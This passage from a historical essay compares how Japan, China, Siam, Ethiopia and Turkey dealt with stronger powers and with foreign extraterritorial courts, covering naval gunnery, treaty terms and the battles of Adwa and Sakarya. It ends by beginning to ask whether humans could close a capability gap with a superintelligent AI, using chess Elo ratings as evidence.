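| Japan, two governments | 3.4 each | 20 | 22.3 | −2.3 |
| China, one government | 79.7 | 180 | 645.2 | −465.2 |
| China, two governments | 18.4 and 3.4 | 180 | 55.0 | 125.0 |

So the same kind of pressure pushes Japan to unite and China to divide.

In the last step of the model, a government can push through reforms such as a land survey only where it has some strength, because it has to overcome the people who lose from them. A united Japan has strength everywhere. In divided China, the northern government's strength runs out 2.7 units from its border and the coastal government's after about 0.8, which leaves more than 14 of the 18 units with no effective government. Extending control inland costs so much that reform pays if it triples income, but not if it raises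 income from 10 to 22.5. Officials who disagree about the likely gains will therefore disagree about whether to reform, as Chinese officials did.

### How well the model fits

Some of the history fits the model closely. In 1874 senior officials argued over whether to spend on defending the coast or the northwestern frontier, where Russia was advancing. The court tried to do both. It cut the budget for its two main modern fleets to 4 million taels, much less than they needed, and for the next few years the arsenals mainly made ammunition for Zuo Zongtang's northwestern campaign in Xinjiang.

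Provinces also controlled much of the money. From the 1850s they collected the *lijin*, a tax on goods in transit, and kept most of it. Nobody knows exactly how much they had, but the government's reported silver revenue rose from 105 million to 235 million taels between 1903 and 1908, when the provinces had reason to declare hidden income. The court never fully trusted the provinces, and the provinces could not set up new administrative bodies without its approval. As a result, the central government could not carry out reforms, and the provinces were not free to do so themselves.

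The model is less convincing about the cause of this. The court first let the provinces raise their own armies and taxes in the 1850s to fight the Taiping rebels, and the threat from foreign navies then gave it a reason to leave those powers in place. The rebellion might have had the same effect without any foreign threat.

The authors also chose illustrative numbers that make the switch easy to see, so we can't use the example to judge whether the real China was too big for one government to defend. They argue that Korea and Vietnam lost their independence because they were too small. If a country can be too large or too small, and nobody sets the limits in advance, almost any outcome fits the model.

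### Low taxes before the West arrived

Sng and Moriguchi (2014) argue in *Asia's Little Divergence* that China's government was already weak before the Western powers threatened it. They estimate that in the late 1830s it collected at most 2 per cent of national income in tax. In Japan, the shogun's government directly ruled about 15 per cent of the country and collected more than 15 per cent of income there in tax. Other lords often taxed more heavily.

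They attribute the difference to corruption and distance. Suppose peasants revolt if they lose more than a share r of their harvest. The ruler takes τ in tax and local officials take θ for themselves, so the ruler can safely set

τ = r − θ

If peasants tolerate losing 30 per cent and officials steal 10, the ruler can take 20, but only 5 if officials steal 25. In a large country the ruler can audit fewer places, so officials steal more and the ruler has to keep taxes low. Economic growth can make this worse by giving officials more to steal.

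The shogun supervised 40 to 50 local magistrates, while the Chinese emperor supervised about 1,500. According to one estimate that Sng and Moriguchi cite, a typical Chinese magistrate in the early nineteenth century made 30,000 taels a year illegally. At that rate, 1,500 magistrates would have made 45 million taels, more than the roughly 40 million taels of tax silver that reached the government. Estimates of bribery are shaky, but the tax records show a similar problem. China's revenue peaked in the first half of the eighteenth century and then declined, although its population kept growing until about 1850.

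The national income figures are rough too, since they assume everyone lived on a bare subsistence amount of grain. This probably makes both tax shares too high, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. A more serious problem is that after 1850 China found new revenue in customs duties and the *lijin*, which paid for the arsenals and shipyards. Low taxes help explain why so little money was available at the start, but not why it was split among four separate fleets.

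### Whether self-strengthening failed

Elman thinks historians have judged the programme too harshly because of how it ended, and the historian Tonio Andrade has defended it on similar grounds. *China and the World History of Science* points out that before 1894 many observers rated China's forces above Japan's, if only for their size. After the war, people in both countries rewrote the previous thirty years as a story of Japanese success and Chinese failure. Even Fryer, who had spent decades translating science into Chinese, wrote in May 1895 that the language was doomed and that English would eventually replace it as China's language of learning.

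Good evidence supports Elman. At the battle of the Yalu, the Chinese ships had thicker armour and could fire a heavier single salvo. Fung argues in *Testing the Self-Strengthening* that Chinese troops on land were well equipped early in the war. According to Elman's summary, Fung blames their defeats on poorer training and on being outnumbered in the main battles.

The gunnery at the Yalu supports a harsher view. Chinese crews scored 10 hits with 197 rounds from their 12-inch guns and 58 hits with 482 rounds from smaller guns, or about 10 per cent overall. The Japanese hit with about 15 per cent. They also had more quick-firing guns and could fire three times the weight of metal that the Chinese could in sustained fire. If heavy and light shells hit equally often, Japan landed about four and a half times as much metal on its targets as China did.

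About half of the Chinese 12-inch rounds were solid shot with no explosive. Corrupt suppliers had filled some shells with cement, including one that hit the Japanese ship *Matsushima*. A British observer reported that the Chinese ships had only half their proper crews, although someone was collecting wages for full crews.

The quick-firing guns were a technical advantage, but China had access to this technology too, and Jiangnan had made ten such guns by 1892. The cement, the missing sailors and the absent southern fleets were failures of organisation. Elman disagrees with Koyama and colleagues less than it first appears, since he also thinks China's regional divisions and poor training did more damage than inferior technology. Mark Koyama (2020) makes a related point in a review of a book on Japan's development when he writes that reformers such as Li wanted to modernise China, and that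 the question is whether they could overcome the people who benefited from the existing system.

They disagree more about where China was heading. Elman sees the arsenals and technical schools as the beginning of China's industrial revolution. That may be true of the engineers they trained, but the navy was in trouble before the war. Jiangnan had stopped building warships, Fuzhou was losing its funding, and budget cuts had limited Li's plans to expand the northern fleet. This decline happened before anyone knew who would win, so it can't be an artifact of hindsight.

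China's experience shows that a weaker state needs more than access to technology it can copy. Li could order a battleship from Germany, but that did not make the southern fleets come to its aid or stop his suppliers from cheating him. Rivalry among the treaty powers did not make up for these problems, and China did not end extraterritoriality until 1943, as Lai (2014) notes in *Sovereignty and “Civilization”*.

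## Siam's treaty revision without a military victory

Siam never defeated a treaty power, but it ended the last foreign rights over its courts in January 1939, four years before China did. Treaty revision therefore did not require a military victory. It took Siam about 83 years, however, and Siam gave up large territories on its eastern and southern borders in the process.

### The Bowring Treaty

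Britain got its treaty with Siam without fighting. Before Sir John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, arrived in 1855, he let the Siamese government know that Britain had many warships in the China Sea, though he disliked the idea of using force. Numnonda, in *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations, 1900-1909*, argues that King Mongkut and his negotiators understood the threat and gave Bowring what he wanted so that Siam would stay independent.

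Britain and Siam signed the treaty on 18 April 1855. The *Treaty of Friendship and Commerce Between Great Britain and Siam* ("The World and Japan" Database) provided for a British consul in Bangkok to try Britons accused of crimes, using English law. He would settle disputes between Britons and Siamese jointly with Siamese officials. Siam could charge only 3 per cent on imports, less than the 5 per cent Japan had to accept in 1866. According to Tarling (1962), the treaty was also meant to replace royal trading monopolies with duties and open up the rice trade. Britain also got a one-sided most-favoured-nation clause, as it later did in Japan. Commissioners from both countries could revise the treaty after ten years, but it had no end date, so Siam could not simply leave it.

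Siam did keep one restriction that later proved useful. Britons could live permanently only in or near Bangkok and buy land only within 24 hours' journey of the city, at the speed of a local boat.

Few Britons lived in Siam in 1855, so the British consul's powers did not seem very important. That changed when Britain and France colonised the neighbouring countries, because Burmese, Lao, Cambodian and Vietnamese people in Siam could then claim foreign protection. According to Suthiwartnarueput's *From Extraterritoriality to Equality*, 22,935 Asians in Siam had this protection by 1909, and France protected 16,215 of them. Siamese diplomats complained that people openly bought and sold French letters of protection with the names left blank, and that criminals applied for them before committing crimes.

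Siam first gained some jurisdiction over British subjects in the north, where those from Burma traded in teak and often got into disputes. A consul in distant Bangkok could not easily collect evidence or bring witnesses to court. In 1874 Siam and the government of British India agreed that Siamese courts in three northern provinces could try British subjects for gang robberies committed there. Under a treaty of 1883, Siamese judges in Chiang Mai tried all civil and criminal cases involving British subjects. The British consul there could attend, and could transfer a case to his own court if the defendant was British. Consuls transferred only three cases between 1884 and 1902. In 1883 neither Japan nor China had comparable power over British subjects.

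### The crisis of 1893

In 1884 France established a protectorate over Annam, in what is now Vietnam, and later claimed on Annam's behalf all the Siamese territory east of the Mekong. On 13 July 1893 two French gunboats forced their way upriver to Bangkok. A week later France demanded the territory and an indemnity. Siam accepted all but one of the conditions, so France broke off relations and blockaded Bangkok.

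King Chulalongkorn's government had counted on help from Britain, which had the largest commercial interests in Siam, but Britain offered only friendly advice. On 29 July Siam gave in, and France then made further demands because of the delay. It occupied the port of Chantabun (now Chanthaburi) and made Siam demilitarise a 25-kilometre-wide strip along its own side of the Mekong.

The crisis had also caused a serious dispute between Britain and France. On 15 January 1896 they declared that neither would send troops into the basin of the Chao Phraya, the river that runs through central Siam. This left central Siam as an independent buffer between them. But Siam was not a party to the declaration, and its eastern provinces and most of its territory on the Malay Peninsula lay outside the protected area. Siam lost land in both places over the next thirteen years.

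### Territory for jurisdiction

Siam gave up territory in three treaties that also limited foreign jurisdiction.

| Treaty | What Siam gave up | What Siam gained |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1904 | Melouprey and Bassac (about 12,000 square miles, or 31,000 square kilometres), Luang Prabang west of the Mekong, and some smaller areas | Siamese courts for French subjects in four northern provinces, and limits on whom France could protect |
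| France, 1907 | Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon | Siamese courts across the country for France's Asian subjects, and the return of Dan Sai and Kratt (now Trat) |
| Britain, 1909 | Kelantan, Trengganu, Kedah and Perlis | Siamese courts for all British subjects, and a £4 million railway loan |

Siam could have conceded less to France if the French government had kept to the agreement the two governments made in 1902. Under that agreement, France would leave Chantabun in return for Melouprey and Bassac. Supporters of colonial expansion in Paris attacked it, and the foreign minister dropped it. The 1904 treaty also required Siam to give up Luang Prabang west of the Mekong and its right to object to doubtful names on the French lists of protected people. However, French protection would now pass only to a protected person's children and not to later generations.

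The idea for the 1907 exchange came from Fernand Bernard, a French officer marking out the new border. He thought Dan Sai and Kratt were of little use to France, which wanted Battambang and Siem Reap, where the temples of Angkor stand. In return for these provinces, most Asians who registered with France after the treaty came under ordinary Siamese courts. Those already registered went before special Siamese courts, where the French consul could still intervene until Siam completed its legal codes. Both groups had to pay Siamese taxes but could now live, travel and own property anywhere in Siam. French citizens remained under their own consul's jurisdiction in most of the country.

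Many people thought that France would eventually take Battambang and Siem Reap anyway. If they were right, Siam got something in return for land it was going to lose, so its real loss was smaller than it looks on a map.

Britain and Siam discussed Britain's courts there from 1902 to 1905 without reaching agreement. Numnonda credits two later developments with reviving the talks: plans for a railway down the Malay Peninsula, and the French treaty of 1907. British subjects wanted the property rights that France's Asian subjects had just received. The British treaty went further than the French one because it put Europeans as well as Asians under Siamese courts. But a European legal adviser had to sit in any trial of a British defendant. If the defendant was British by birth or naturalisation and not of Asian descent, the adviser's opinion decided the case.

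Edward Strobel, the American general adviser to the Siamese government, had favoured giving up the Malay states because he thought they would always cause trouble. Critics in the local press said Siam had given up far too much, since its courts were improving and it would soon have won the same concessions for nothing. Denmark's 1913 treaty gives them some support, because Denmark accepted similar terms without receiving any land. But Denmark had less at stake, and could see that the British arrangement had worked for four years.

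### Legal codes and foreign advisers

Siam's old laws gave the treaty powers a plausible reason to keep their own courts. One punishment for stealing from the treasury was to pour molten silver down the thief's throat. A case could also pass several times between a court, a council of judges and the officials who decided the sentence.

The government set up a ministry of justice in 1892, reorganised the courts and opened a law school. In 1903–04 the Bangkok courts had 12,322 cases and left only 177 unfinished. Siam brought in a penal code in 1908 but did not complete its other codes until 1935.

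Siam hired foreign advisers for this work and divided the posts among different countries. The financial adviser was usually English and the legislative adviser French. Georges Padoux, who directed work on the penal code, was also the French consul-general in Bangkok, which made it easier for France to trust the result. The first general adviser was Belgian, and his successors were American. Oblas (1972) found that Siam turned to an American after failing to find a loyal and capable European. The Siamese diplomat Phya Suriya also expected American influence in Asia to grow.

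In 1898 Japan, which had just negotiated the end of British courts on its own soil, asked for Japanese courts in Siam. Siam agreed, but only until it had finished its legal codes. The treaty was the first to set a condition for ending foreign jurisdiction in Siam, and other countries later adopted the same condition.

### The First World War and the American treaty

Siam declared war on Germany and Austria-Hungary on 22 July 1917 and sent aviation, motor transport and medical units to France. It benefited from its allies' military victory, because the peace treaties cancelled German, Austrian and Hungarian rights in Siam.

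The war also gave Siam a seat at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, where it asked Britain, France and the United States to give up their rights too. Its delegates had good evidence from Siam's special courts, which had heard 1,947 cases involving British subjects since 1909. The appeal court had agreed with a British consul's objections in only six of them, and no consul had transferred a case to his own court in that time.

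Britain refused to discuss its legal rights, and France would go no further than Britain had. The United States had less to lose. About ten years earlier, only 155 Americans had lived in Siam, nearly all of them missionaries, and direct trade with the United States had made up about 3 per cent of Siam's foreign trade. Even so, the State Department had turned down a treaty like Britain's at the time. It pointed out that Britain had received territory in return, and worried that China and Korea would ask for the same concession. It offered instead to end American jurisdiction once Siam issued its legal codes (Oblas 1971).

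President Woodrow Wilson had met the Siamese delegates in Paris and sympathised with them. In February 1920 he told the State Department that he wanted to go "as far as is prudent and possible" to meet their wishes. The two countries signed a treaty on 16 December, and the United States asked for no territory in return. Siamese courts would now try Americans, but American officials could take over a case against an American until five years after Siam completed its legal codes.

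The treaty also recognised Siam's right to set its own tariffs, but Siam could raise duties on American goods only when every other treaty power had agreed without asking for anything in return. A similar condition had stopped the 1878 American treaty with Japan from taking effect.

### Sayre's negotiations in Europe

Siam therefore had to persuade all the remaining powers. In 1924 it sent Francis Sayre, its American adviser on foreign affairs, to visit their governments one after another.

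France agreed fairly readily to a new treaty. It had already obtained promises of jobs for French lawyers and French teaching in Siamese schools. After a drunk Siamese man attacked a French citizen, the French government delayed the signing by two weeks to find out whether he had acted out of hatred of foreigners. France signed on 14 February 1925.

Britain was more difficult, because its subjects had been able to own property throughout Siam since 1909 and Siam had little left to offer. On 24 February the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Sayre that Siam could raise its import duty from 3 to 5 per cent but could not have tariff autonomy. He would not consider giving up Britain's legal rights until five years after the codes were complete.

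Sayre argued that the American terms would protect Britain better. Britain's existing right to transfer cases shrank whenever Siam issued a new code, and would disappear with the last one. The American version covered every kind of case and would continue for five years after the last code. Siam also intended to keep its British legal advisers, regardless of the treaty's terms. Sayre pointed out that high tariffs would hurt Siamese farmers, who needed cheap imports, more than British merchants. He offered to limit duties on the main British goods to 5 per cent for ten years.

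Britain signed on 14 July 1925. Foreign Office staff told Sayre that this surprised them more than anyone, because they had planned to keep the old rights until Siam finished its legal codes. Siam signed the last of the other treaties in 1926, and its new tariff took effect in March 1927.

Suthiwartnarueput gives Sayre most of the credit, since Britain and France had held out for more than four years after the American treaty. But Suthiwartnarueput consulted Sayre and used his private papers, so he may have overrated Sayre's role. Britain was also giving up less than it seemed, because Siamese courts had been trying British subjects since 1909.

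The last codes came into force on 1 October 1935, so the powers could still take over some cases until October 1940. In November 1936 Siam gave a year's notice that it was ending its treaties, as their terms allowed, and asked the powers to give up this right early. Britain did so in a new treaty of 23 November 1937, which also dropped the limits on duties. France was the last to ratify its new treaty, on 27 January 1939.

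### Whether the buffer explains the revision

Rivalry between Britain and France is the usual explanation for Siam's survival, but it may not explain why the treaties changed. The 1896 declaration restricted the movement of troops but did nothing to close foreign courts. Kayaoglu also gives evidence that the powers stayed united over these courts. The timing counts against rivalry too. Siam won its first share of jurisdiction in 1874, nearly twenty years before the crisis, and most of its larger gains came after April 1904, when Britain and France settled many of their colonial disputes in the Entente Cordiale.

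Rivalry between Britain and France could even have made extraterritoriality worse. When rumours spread that France planned to protect Siam's Chinese residents, London told its minister in Bangkok, Maurice de Bunsen, to prepare to act as their consular agent instead. De Bunsen was alarmed at the idea of protecting 100,000 people in Bangkok alone. Neither country went ahead.

Siam used agreements with one power in its negotiations with another. In 1899 it persuaded Britain to limit who could register as a British subject, partly because Chulalongkorn wanted a precedent to show France. The French treaty of 1907 then helped bring about the British treaty of 1909. Growing German influence in Siam gave Britain another reason to want a treaty, and in 1909 Britain also made Siam promise not to cede or lease land in the south to any other government.

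Rivalry therefore seems to have helped Siam revise its treaties at times, but it mattered more for keeping the country independent. Siam needed that independence to negotiate, since most places where Britain had courts came under colonial rule before they could negotiate an end to those courts. Staying independent gave Siam time to reform its own courts and find something to offer each power.

Siam narrowed the capability gap in law and administration, though with a lot of foreign help, but it was still far weaker militarily than Britain or France. Chulalongkorn and his ministers knew that they could not defend the country by force. Britain hesitated in 1925 because of concerns about trade and the courts, whereas in 1894 British officials had doubted that they could enforce their treaty rights against Japan.

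Siam's weakness helps explain why it gave up so much more than Japan and took about forty years longer to end foreign jurisdiction. Its method also depended on the stronger side being willing to bargain. In 1893 France took the land it wanted and gave up none of its legal rights in return.

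## Ethiopia and Turkey: two victories and what they won

Unlike Siam, Ethiopia and Turkey fought over their terms and won. Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army in 1896 and gained recognition as an independent state. In 1922 Turkey drove out a Greek army that had Britain's support, and a year later the treaty powers gave up their courts there. Turkey has stayed independent since, but Ethiopia agreed to new foreign courts in 1908 and lost its independence to Italy in 1936.

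### One treaty in two languages

Menelik II had just claimed the Ethiopian throne when he signed the *Treaty of Wuchale* with the Italian envoy Pietro Antonelli on 2 May 1889. The treaty let Italy keep a strip of highland behind the Red Sea port of Massawa, and this strip became part of Italy's colony of Eritrea. It also gave both countries some extraterritoriality. Each would try its own nationals when they were accused of crimes in the other's territory.

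The two countries fell out over Article 17. In the Italian version, Menelik consented to use the Italian government for all his dealings with other powers, which Italy took to mean that Ethiopia was its protectorate. In the Amharic version, he could use the Italian government if he wished. Article 19 gave both versions equal authority.

Italy announced its protectorate to the other powers in October 1889. Menelik learned of it the next year from his correspondence with European monarchs, mainly Queen Victoria, according to *Ethiopia, International Law and the First World War*.

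Rubenson (1964), in *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty*, blames Antonelli, who knew Amharic and worded the Italian draft himself. Italy had earlier offered to act as Menelik's "postman", and Antonelli turned this offer into an obligation, but only in the Italian text. Giglio (1964), in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli*, blames him less. He thinks Antonelli and Menelik agreed that the article should be optional, and that Antonelli left the Italian wording alone because he gave more weight to spoken agreements than written ones. On either account, Menelik never agreed to a protectorate.

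Menelik renounced the treaty in February 1893 and informed the European governments. Italy claimed that an African ruler could not do this once a power had announced a protectorate over him. The Russian foreign minister, Nikolay Giers, disagreed, pointing out that Ethiopia's kings were Christians who sent and received embassies. Menelik seems to have had the better legal case, but Italian troops still occupied much of the northern province of Tigray in 1895.

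### Rifles from rival suppliers

Menelik could fight back because he had spent years buying guns. The military history site Weapons and Warfare estimates that his army had as many as 100,000 breech-loading rifles in 1896.

Italy had supplied many of them. The Treaty of Wuchale let the emperor, and nobody else in Ethiopia, import arms through Massawa, and Italian soldiers escorted the caravans to the border. *Firearms and Princely Power in Ethiopia in the Nineteenth Century* (Caulk, 1972) cites a list that Italian officials drew up three weeks before the battle of Adwa. By their count, Italy had helped Menelik acquire over 14,000 muzzle-loaders, about as many Remington rifles, and 5,800 Vetterli rifles and carbines. If both estimates are roughly right, about a fifth of his breech-loaders came with Italian help. The Italian records were very incomplete, so the real share may have been higher.

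When relations with Italy broke down, Menelik bought more weapons from Italy's rivals. According to Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia*, France supplied Gras rifles to hold back Italian expansion, and Russia supplied Berdan rifles to help a fellow Orthodox country. Çakar writes that Sarkis Terzian, a merchant who had dealt in furs and ivory, brought modern weapons from Marseille through the French port of Djibouti in return for trading privileges.

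Ethiopia could make very little of this weaponry itself, though it had a cartridge factory and a powder mill. Caulk found that the new rifles did not lead to a European-style army. Provincial lords still brought their own men to war, and many stockpiled guns too.

### The battle of Adwa

Menelik called the country to arms in September 1895. By the end of February 1896 he was camped near Adwa, in Tigray, with somewhere between 73,000 and more than 100,000 men. General Oreste Baratieri faced him with 56 guns and between 14,500 and 17,800 men, including several thousand Eritrean soldiers.

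Both armies were running out of food. Baratieri had enough for less than five days and suggested retreating, after which the Ethiopians might have dispersed to look for supplies. But the government in Rome wanted a victory, and his generals argued that a retreat would ruin morale. He sent three brigades forward by night to occupy high ground, with a fourth in reserve.

The brigade on the left went too far, apparently because two places had similar names and the Italian map was unreliable. At dawn on 1 March, several kilometres from any support, it ran into the main Ethiopian force. Baratieri ordered the right-hand brigade to help, but it marched into the wrong valley. The Ethiopians could then attack the brigades separately, and by midday Baratieri had ordered a retreat.

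About 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side died, and the Ethiopians captured nearly 4,000 more, along with all the artillery and 11,000 rifles. Estimates of the Ethiopian dead range from about 3,900 to 7,000.

Italy had better rifles than the ones its soldiers carried at Adwa, but Baratieri was short of money and wanted to use up his old cartridges first. So both sides had broadly similar rifles, and the Ethiopians had at least four times as many men. Ethiopia had bought enough weapons to take advantage of its larger numbers, even though it had not matched Italian industry.

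Menelik did not try to drive the Italians out of Eritrea. His army was hungry, and he feared that Italy would send a larger force. In the peace treaty of 26 October 1896, Italy cancelled the Treaty of Wuchale and recognised Ethiopia's "absolute and unlimited" independence. Italy kept Eritrea and paid 10 million lire for the upkeep of the Italian prisoners.

Other powers quickly changed how they dealt with Menelik. Britain signed a treaty with him in May 1897 that let arms for the emperor cross British territory (UK Treaty Series). This time both sides agreed that a French translation would settle any dispute over the English and Amharic texts.

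### New foreign courts in 1908

Extraterritoriality grew again after the victory. In August 1906 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Parliament that Ethiopia had not exempted any foreign power's subjects from its courts (Hansard, 1906). France obtained such an exemption less than two years later.

The Franco-Ethiopian treaty of 10 January 1908, often called the Klobukowski Treaty after the French envoy, put disputes between French citizens under the French consul until Ethiopia's legal system matched those of Europe. An Ethiopian judge and a French consular representative would jointly hear cases between French and Ethiopian people, and the emperor would decide if the two disagreed. *Conflict of Law Rules in the Early 20th Century Ethiopia* (Menkir, 2025) adds that other foreigners later came under the same rules. Britain, for example, claimed jurisdiction over its own subjects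 through most-favoured-nation clauses.

Feyissa, in *European Extraterritoriality in Semicolonial Ethiopia*, considers this system weak compared with those in Asia, and the emperor's deciding vote supports that view. But the system lasted longer than most. After Britain helped expel the Italians in 1941, Ethiopia had to appoint foreign judges to its highest courts, and Feyissa dates the effective end of extraterritoriality to about 1965, more than twenty years after China ended it.

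Ethiopia accepted French courts despite its victory at Adwa because France had the largest economic interests in the country and controlled Djibouti, on which Menelik depended for arms and trade. Menelik was also ill, and the powers were already planning for the collapse of his state. The *Agreement between the United Kingdom, France, and Italy, respecting Abyssinia* (1907), signed in December 1906, committed the three neighbouring powers to respect Ethiopia's independence but divided the country into spheres of influence in case it broke up. They had not consulted Menelik, who replied that the agreement did not limit his sovereign rights.

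The British minister in Addis Ababa had also warned Menelik in June 1906 that Ethiopia would stay independent only if it put its internal affairs in order, and urged him to employ European legal advisers. Menelik set up a cabinet with nine ministries the following year. Beating Italy had proved that Ethiopia could defend itself, but complaints about its courts and administration remained.

### Forty years later

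Menelik was keen on foreign technology, and as early as 1874 he had written to the ruler of Egypt for help finding skilled people. TWL Ethiopia's *Innovation and Change* repeats an Italian doctor's joke that if a foreigner had proposed an escalator to the moon, Menelik would have told him to try it. But his interest was not enough to create industry. Ethiopia had nothing like the engineering college, mass schooling and land tax that had helped Japan replace its foreign experts, and a French company built and ran Ethiopia's only railway.

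The spread of rifles also made the country harder to govern. In 1909 a governor in Tigray raised more than 9,000 men with rifles and machine guns to keep out a general from the capital, and government troops won only when reinforcements arrived. A central government that had to fight its own governors could not easily tax them or build schools in their provinces.

Buying weapons can close a capability gap for a while, but the gap opens again if the other side keeps improving faster. Suppose the two armies' equipment was equally good in 1896, and Italy's then improved 3 percentage points a year faster. After 39 years the ratio between them would be

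e^(0.03 × 39) ≈ 3.2

so Italy's equipment would be more than three times as good. The growth rates are invented, and one number cannot capture the difference between having an air force and not having one. In 1930 the future emperor, Haile Selassie, had a single airworthy plane to use against a rebel army, and Caulk reports that it had a striking effect.

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935 with tanks and several hundred aircraft, and soon began using mustard gas. Ethiopia had almost no aircraft or anti-aircraft guns. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936.

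### The Ottoman capitulations

In the Ottoman Empire, extraterritoriality began as a favour from a stronger state. Sultans exempted Venetian, Genoese and other merchants from local justice under grants called capitulations, from the Latin for the chapters of a document. Suleiman the Magnificent gave such privileges to the French king in 1536. By the nineteenth century the balance of power had reversed. *A Victorian Embarrassment* describes how Europeans had come to treat the sultans' favours as rights.

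By the early twentieth century, Kayaoglu counts fifteen Western states that claimed jurisdiction over their citizens in the empire. The empire also needed their consent to raise import duties, which were 8 per cent from the early 1860s and 11 per cent from 1907. As in Siam, consuls extended protection to many local people. A British diplomat complained in 1855 that his colleagues gave the privileges of British subjects much too lightly.

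The Ottoman government began a long programme of legal reform in 1839. It adopted commercial and criminal codes based on French ones, set up new courts and declared Muslims and non-Muslims equal before the law. In 1856, after the Ottomans had fought on the winning side in the Crimean War, the Treaty of Paris admitted the empire to the "advantages" of European public law. The grand vizier, Ali Pasha, complained at the peace talks that the capitulations created "a multiplicity of Governments within the Government". The powers promised a conference in Constantinople on the subject, but it never met.

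Reform continued for decades without ending the consular courts. Augusti argues in *What Kind of End for the Ottoman Empire?* that the wording of 1856 made the empire look like a member of the European system without giving it equal standing, and that borrowing Western law made it more dependent on the powers. The reforms also left family matters to religious courts, and as long as reform was incomplete, the powers could always find a reason to delay giving up the consular courts.

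The Ottomans also gave up a useful bargaining chip in 1867, when they let foreigners own land in return for jurisdiction over disputes about that land. The consular courts kept most of their other powers. Japan refused to open its interior until Britain had agreed to close its consular courts in Japan altogether.

### Abolition by decree and the Treaty of Sèvres

The First World War gave the Ottoman government a chance to abolish the capitulations. On 9 September 1914, while still neutral, it announced that they would end on 1 October. Germany and Austria-Hungary protested along with their enemies Britain, France and Russia, even though the Ottomans had signed a secret alliance with Germany in August. But none of the powers was free to enforce its rights, and each wanted either Ottoman help or neutrality. The government closed the consular courts, raised import duties and, seven weeks after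 the announcement, entered the war on Germany's side.

Abolition lasted only as long as the Ottomans could defend it. They surrendered in October 1918, and Allied troops occupied Constantinople. On 10 August 1920 the sultan's government signed the Treaty of Sèvres, which restored the capitulations and extended them to Allied countries that had not held them before the war. Britain, France, Italy and Japan, which had ended foreign courts on its own soil only 21 years earlier, would each appoint a member of a commission to design a new legal system for Turkey.

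### The war of 1919–1922

A Greek army landed at Smyrna (now Izmir) in May 1919 with the approval of Britain, France and the United States. Mustafa Kemal, an Ottoman general later known as Atatürk, organised resistance in Anatolia, and in April 1920 his supporters set up a rival government at Ankara. They rejected the Treaty of Sèvres.

The Greeks advanced far inland in 1921, until Kemal's army stopped them on the Sakarya River, west of Ankara, in a battle that lasted from 23 August to 13 September. The Turks attacked on 26 August 1922. They reached Smyrna in two weeks, and much of the city burned soon afterwards. Both armies destroyed towns and killed civilians during the war.

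Kemal's troops then moved towards the straits between the Aegean and the Black Sea, where a small British force held the town of Chanak (now Çanakkale). France and Italy withdrew their soldiers from the position. The British cabinet asked the dominions for help, but most would not commit troops. The two sides agreed to an armistice on 11 October. Britain, though undefeated, now had to choose between a new war and a new treaty.

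### How united the powers were at Lausanne

The peace conference opened at Lausanne, in Switzerland, on 20 November 1922. The powers disagreed about several matters. Britain cared most about the straits and the oil-rich province of Mosul, while France wanted Turkey to repay the Ottoman debt, much of which French investors held. But Kayaoglu finds that they took the same position on extraterritoriality. They asked for foreign judges or similar safeguards if the consular courts closed. The chief Turkish delegate, İsmet Pasha, refused anything that would bring back the capitulations under another name.

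The conference broke down in February 1923, partly over this question, but none of the powers went to war to make Turkey give in. Talks resumed in April, and the two sides signed a treaty on 24 July.

| | Sèvres, 1920 | Lausanne, 1923 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign courts | Restored and extended to more Allied states | Abolished |
| Foreign role in Turkish justice | A four-power commission to design a new system | A few foreign legal advisers, employed by Turkey for at least five years |
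| Finances | British, French and Italian control of the budget | No foreign control of the budget, but limits on import duties for five years |
| Armed forces | About 50,000 men | No general limit |
| Smyrna | Greek administration | Turkish |

The foreign advisers came from countries that had stayed neutral in the war. They could receive complaints about the courts but could not judge cases. Turkey regained control of its tariffs in 1929.

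Turkish law had changed little between the two treaties, so legal reform cannot explain why their terms differed so much. Turkey adopted a civil code based on Switzerland's only in 1926, three years after the powers had agreed to give up their courts. The military victory left the powers with no good way to resist, which more than eighty years of reform had not done. Kayaoglu's general argument, that Western states closed their courts where a state-run legal system existed, may still explain part of the outcome, because the Ottoman codes made it easier for the powers to accept Turkish courts at that point.

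Turkey also used its victory better than Ethiopia did. It ended foreign jurisdiction completely, then built up the schools, industry and central administration that Ethiopia lacked. It is harder to say how much these changes protected Turkey, because no great power invaded it in the following decades as Italy invaded Ethiopia.

### Whether divided powers won both wars

Both victories depended partly on divisions among the powers. Menelik could not have armed his men without foreign sellers. The Ankara government received gold and weapons from Soviet Russia, which renounced the Russian capitulations in a treaty of March 1921. France made a separate peace in October 1921 and left southern Anatolia, and Italy withdrew its troops from the south-west the same year. A united alliance might have forced Turkey to accept at least some of the terms of Sèvres.

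Still, rivalry among the powers did not produce either result alone. China could also buy from competing suppliers, but it lost to Japan. No power sent an army to fight beside Menelik, and Britain made agreements with Italy over territory he claimed. In Turkey, the fighting caused some of the division among the powers. France signed its agreement with Ankara five weeks after the battle of the Sakarya, when the Greeks no longer looked likely to win.

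The negotiations at Lausanne are the best evidence that rivalry between the powers does not explain everything, because the powers agreed on keeping their courts in Turkey and still lost them. Japan had given back the Liaodong peninsula in 1895 because it believed that three powers might fight, whereas by 1923 Turkey had good reason to think that nobody would fight for the capitulations.

Rivalry among the powers later hurt Ethiopia. In 1935 Britain and France hoped for Italy's support against Germany, so they left oil out of their sanctions on Italy and kept the Suez Canal open to its troopships. In the months before Italy invaded, they also refused to sell arms to either side. Italy could make its own, but Ethiopia still depended on foreign suppliers, as it had in 1896.

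## What humans have learned from stronger machines in chess, Go and mathematics

Ethiopia's imported rifles were of little use forty years after Adwa, because Italy had kept improving its weapons. People who learn from a stronger machine may also fall behind if the machine keeps improving. Chess and Go players have trained with superhuman programs for years, and in 2026 mathematicians were studying results that AI had found first. Their experience offers some direct evidence on whether humans could catch up with a superintelligent AI by imitating it.

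### How far ahead the chess programs are

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the opponent is rated d points higher, a player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, stood at 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). In May, CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792. With a difference of 988 points, Carlsen would score about one point in 300 games, for example from two draws and 298 losses.

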